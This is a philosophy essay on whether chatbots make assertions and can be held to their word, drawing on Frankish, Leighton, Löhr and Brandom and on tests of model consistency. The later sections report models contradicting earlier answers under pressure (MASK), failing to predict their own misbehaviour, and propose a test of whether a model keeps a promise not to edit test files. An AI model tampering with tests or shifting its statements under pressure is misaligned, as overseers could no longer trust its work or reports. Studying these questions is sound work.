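Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, grants models much more than these critics do, but still denies that they assert. Like other interpretationists, he credits a system with whatever beliefs and desires best predict what it does. In one of his trials, ChatGPT answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also answered that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by assuming that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married there. (In another trial it said Paris.)

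Beliefs alone don't lead to action, so the model must also want something. People tell each other things because they need cooperation to survive. A model has no needs that informing us could satisfy, so Frankish attributes to it a single basic desire, to play the "chat game". A player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would. A chess computer similarly makes moves without wanting the glory of winning. On this view, ChatGPT made a good move when it wrote that Balzac married in Berdychiv, but it didn't inform Frankish of anything, and it never advises, warns or apologises.

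Someone might say the same of people if their talk were our only evidence. Frankish answers that people's talk is connected with everything else they do, and that we have to attribute more desires to them to explain the whole pattern. This reply makes his conclusion depend on how little chatbots did in 2024. Suppose an agent writes "This command will delete your photos" and waits for the user to answer before running it. We can predict both the sentence and the pause by assuming that the agent wants to warn the user. Frankish could insist that a system without needs can't want to warn anyone, but then he would be relying on more than prediction.

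Leighton takes a position between the critics and those who think models are full speakers. He distinguishes being *sensitive* to norms from being *responsible* under them. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that he meant Paris, Texas, a chatbot shows sensitivity by apologising and switching to the replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. A responsible speaker would also recognise the first answer as her own and treat the correction as a reason to change her mind. Leighton calls a model's outputs "commitment-apt" because people can treat them as claims, challenge them and draw conclusions from them, but he thinks the commitments belong to the developers, the businesses that deploy the model and the users.

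Leighton says that this is a difference in kind that better training won't remove, but he limits his claims to current systems. These positions are compatible, because a difference in kind can leave open which side a new system falls on. Part of his evidence is that a model will argue for an action in one conversation and against it in the next, without any pressure to reconcile the two, and future models might not do that.

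### An oven that nobody answers for

Löhr thinks that denying that chatbots assert has a high price. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that goes on learning after you buy it. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, you can complain to Amazon, because you made the contract with Amazon. But suppose Alexa says that it will turn the oven on at six, and you come home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technician finds no defect and reminds you that the device is still learning. Löhr argues:

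1. Assertions and promises normally make someone accountable to the listener.
2. We have no way to describe what chatbots do except as asserting, promising and so on.
3. The company can't predict or control the particular sentences, so it isn't accountable for them.
4. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of being accountable.
5. So there is a *responsibility gap*, where someone should be accountable and nobody is.

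Löhr thinks that either chatbots don't speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers to widen it.

The second premise seems too strong. People say that a clock "says" ten to four without holding the clock to it, and Frankish offers another description of chatbot output, as moves in a game. The third premise is doubtful too. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage when it bites a postman, even if she couldn't predict which postman it would bite. Löhr's case also depends on a product that keeps learning in the customer's home, whereas many chatbots' weights stay fixed between releases.

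He is right that a complaint to Amazon may not give you what you want. After the cold dinner you might want an explanation, a correction, a refund or an apology. A chatbot can often provide the first two, and a company can pay the refund, but perhaps neither can offer real regret. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because apologising takes an agent with capacities they lack. Widening responsibility to cover explanation and correction would therefore be fairly easy, but it wouldn't supply the regret.

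### Speaking for the company

Several philosophers whom Löhr criticises, including Philip Nickel, hold that if anyone asserts something through a chatbot, it is the people or the company behind the chatbot. The obvious comparison is a company's press officer. When she reads out a statement, the company is committed to it, and she may also be accountable if she knows it is false.

A company can tell people things through a chatbot even though nobody there has approved each sentence. If a shop assistant tells you that a kettle has a two-year guarantee, the shop has told you so, even if the manager never heard the conversation, because the shop put the assistant there to answer such questions. A railway that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about trains is in much the same position. If the chatbot wrongly gives 23:10 as the time of the last train, it is fair to say that the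 railway has misinformed the passenger. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case. It would be odd to say that OpenAI told Frankish where Balzac got married, since OpenAI never undertook to tell anyone about Balzac.

In court, companies have claimed legal protection for speech while avoiding the commitments that go with assertion. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, report that OpenAI, sued over a sixteen-year-old's suicide, invoked the right to free speech and argued in the same document that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Elon Musk's company xAI told a court that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, are protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler the previous summer, xAI attributed the posts to a software change outside the model, and the public apology appeared under Grok's name.

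These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the law also protects novels, and novelists don't vouch for the truth of their sentences. But people who ask a chatbot about medicine or trains aren't asking for fiction. If the company disclaims accuracy and the chatbot can't commit to anything, nobody stands behind the answer they get.

Corporations show that a speaker doesn't need feelings to be accountable. People hold a railway company to its published timetable, for example. The company meets Roy's condition because it lasts for years and has money and a reputation to lose. It also has officers who can decide to stand by a statement or withdraw it. A legislature could make a chatbot a legal person too, but suing a chatbot with no assets would be useless. In an opinion piece for Undark (2026), a researcher who studies AI personas warns that even limited personhood would encourage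 "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they did with it.

A user can also assert through a model. If she signs a letter that a chatbot drafted, she is committed to what it says, just like the lawyer who filed a brief citing an invented case. In an interview with Dizikes (2026), published as *Q&A*, Roy calls for someone to be answerable for every public text, whoever or whatever wrote it. His centre at MIT uses AI to find themes in group discussions, but lets the participants check and override the results at each key step. Making a person answerable works for a letter or a public comment, but it doesn't help someone who is alone with a chatbot and asks when the last train leaves, because she doesn't know the answer and so can't vouch for what the chatbot tells her.

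### Whether models keep to what they say

Experimenters can measure whether a model's later outputs fit its earlier ones, regardless of who is accountable for them. In one kind of test, they challenge the model's answers and count how often it reverses them. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the tester replies to every answer, "I don't think that's right." The model then abandons 20 of its correct answers (25%) and 10 of its wrong ones (50%). A model that simply gave in to objections would abandon both at the same rate, so the number of correct answers lost is hard to interpret without the number of wrong answers abandoned.

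The kind of challenge matters too. In Brandom's game, "I don't think that's right" is a weak challenge and "The board in the hall says 22:50" is a strong one. A speaker who stands by her words should hold out against the first and give way to the second. Holding out is not an achievement in itself, since the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept a false baking temperature also held out, even though the other side was right.

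Another kind of test, for which the MASK benchmark can be used, compares what a model says in separate conversations. Models tested on it in early 2025 often contradicted under pressure what they had said when asked neutrally. Monti cites studies which found that the values models express vary with the language of the conversation and other details of context. In one of them, Kovač and colleagues (2023) suggest thinking of a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives instead of an individual with values of its own. If they are right, a contradiction between two conversations may be more like two people disagreeing than one person breaking her word.

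Models have also done poorly on tests that compare their words with their deeds. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are bad at predicting their own misbehaviour. But predicting that you will do something is different from committing to do it. Someone who says "I'll be there at six" is giving her word rather than estimating from her record of punctuality, and she makes the sentence true by turning up.

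A better test of commitment would show a model its own earlier promise, such as "I won't edit the test files", just before it acts. The experimenter would tell the model in one condition that it had written the sentence, and in another that a different model had. If the sentence restrained the model equally in both conditions, it would be working like any other instruction in the context. If the model kept the promise only when told it was its own, and asked to be released when circumstances changed, that would look more like giving one's word.

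### What memory adds

*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes ChatGPT apologizing for advice it had never given. According to the prompt, it had urged a startup's board to appoint a giraffe as chief executive because giraffes are popular with people of all ages. The post makes fun of people who treat a chatbot's apology as a sign that it has reflected on the past and will change. Because ChatGPT never gave the advice, its apology withdrew no commitment. A speaker who kept score of its commitments would have denied giving the advice.

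A product with a memory of past conversations could check. It could also find that it told Ana 23:10 last week, detect that the timetable has since changed, and tell her before she sets out. Leighton argues that this would be retrieval and not ownership, since the stored text only changes which words become likely next. But people also rely on retrieval. A forgetful man can keep his word by writing his promises in a diary and checking it every morning. The promises are his because he treats them as binding even when they become inconvenient, and explains himself when he fails to keep them.

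So memory removes one obstacle but does not settle whether a model can stand by its words. A model that finds its old statement may defend it, correct it or ignore it, and experimenters can count how often it does each. They can also check whether it corrects statements nobody has asked about, and whether it does so when the correction makes it look bad.

### Reliable or bound

Training could in principle make a model do well on all these tests. It might keep to true answers, change its answers when given good reasons, and report its own mistakes unprompted. That would make it reliable, which is different from being bound by its word. A good thermometer is reliable but isn't bound by anything. A friend who often breaks her promises is unreliable, but she was still bound by them, which is why you are annoyed with her.

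The difference is easiest to see after a lapse. Someone bound by her word treats the lapse as hers to repair, even if the other person hasn't noticed. But a developer can also reward a model for making repairs, and a model that always made them would behave like a conscientious person. Anyone who still denied that the model was bound by its word would need to point to something other than its behaviour.

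According to Almotahari, Butlin and Viebahn, models lack something that assertion requires, which is an interest that someone's disregard or distrust could damage. On this view, two speakers might behave alike although only one of them asserted anything. The view is coherent, but it makes whether a model asserts anything depend on whether anything can be good or bad for it, which testing its consistency could not settle.

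For Brandom, commitment is a status that people give each other by keeping score, not something hidden inside the speaker. People can therefore admit a new kind of player, but deciding to do so isn't enough, since they could then decide that a parrot was committed to what it squawked. The score has to affect what the new player does afterwards. A model that remembered its claims and repaired them would meet that condition better than one that apologised for the giraffe. People would still have to decide what they could demand of the model. If a chatbot like this told Ana the wrong time, it could give her a correction and a full account of the mistake, but she would have to ask the railway to pay for her taxi.
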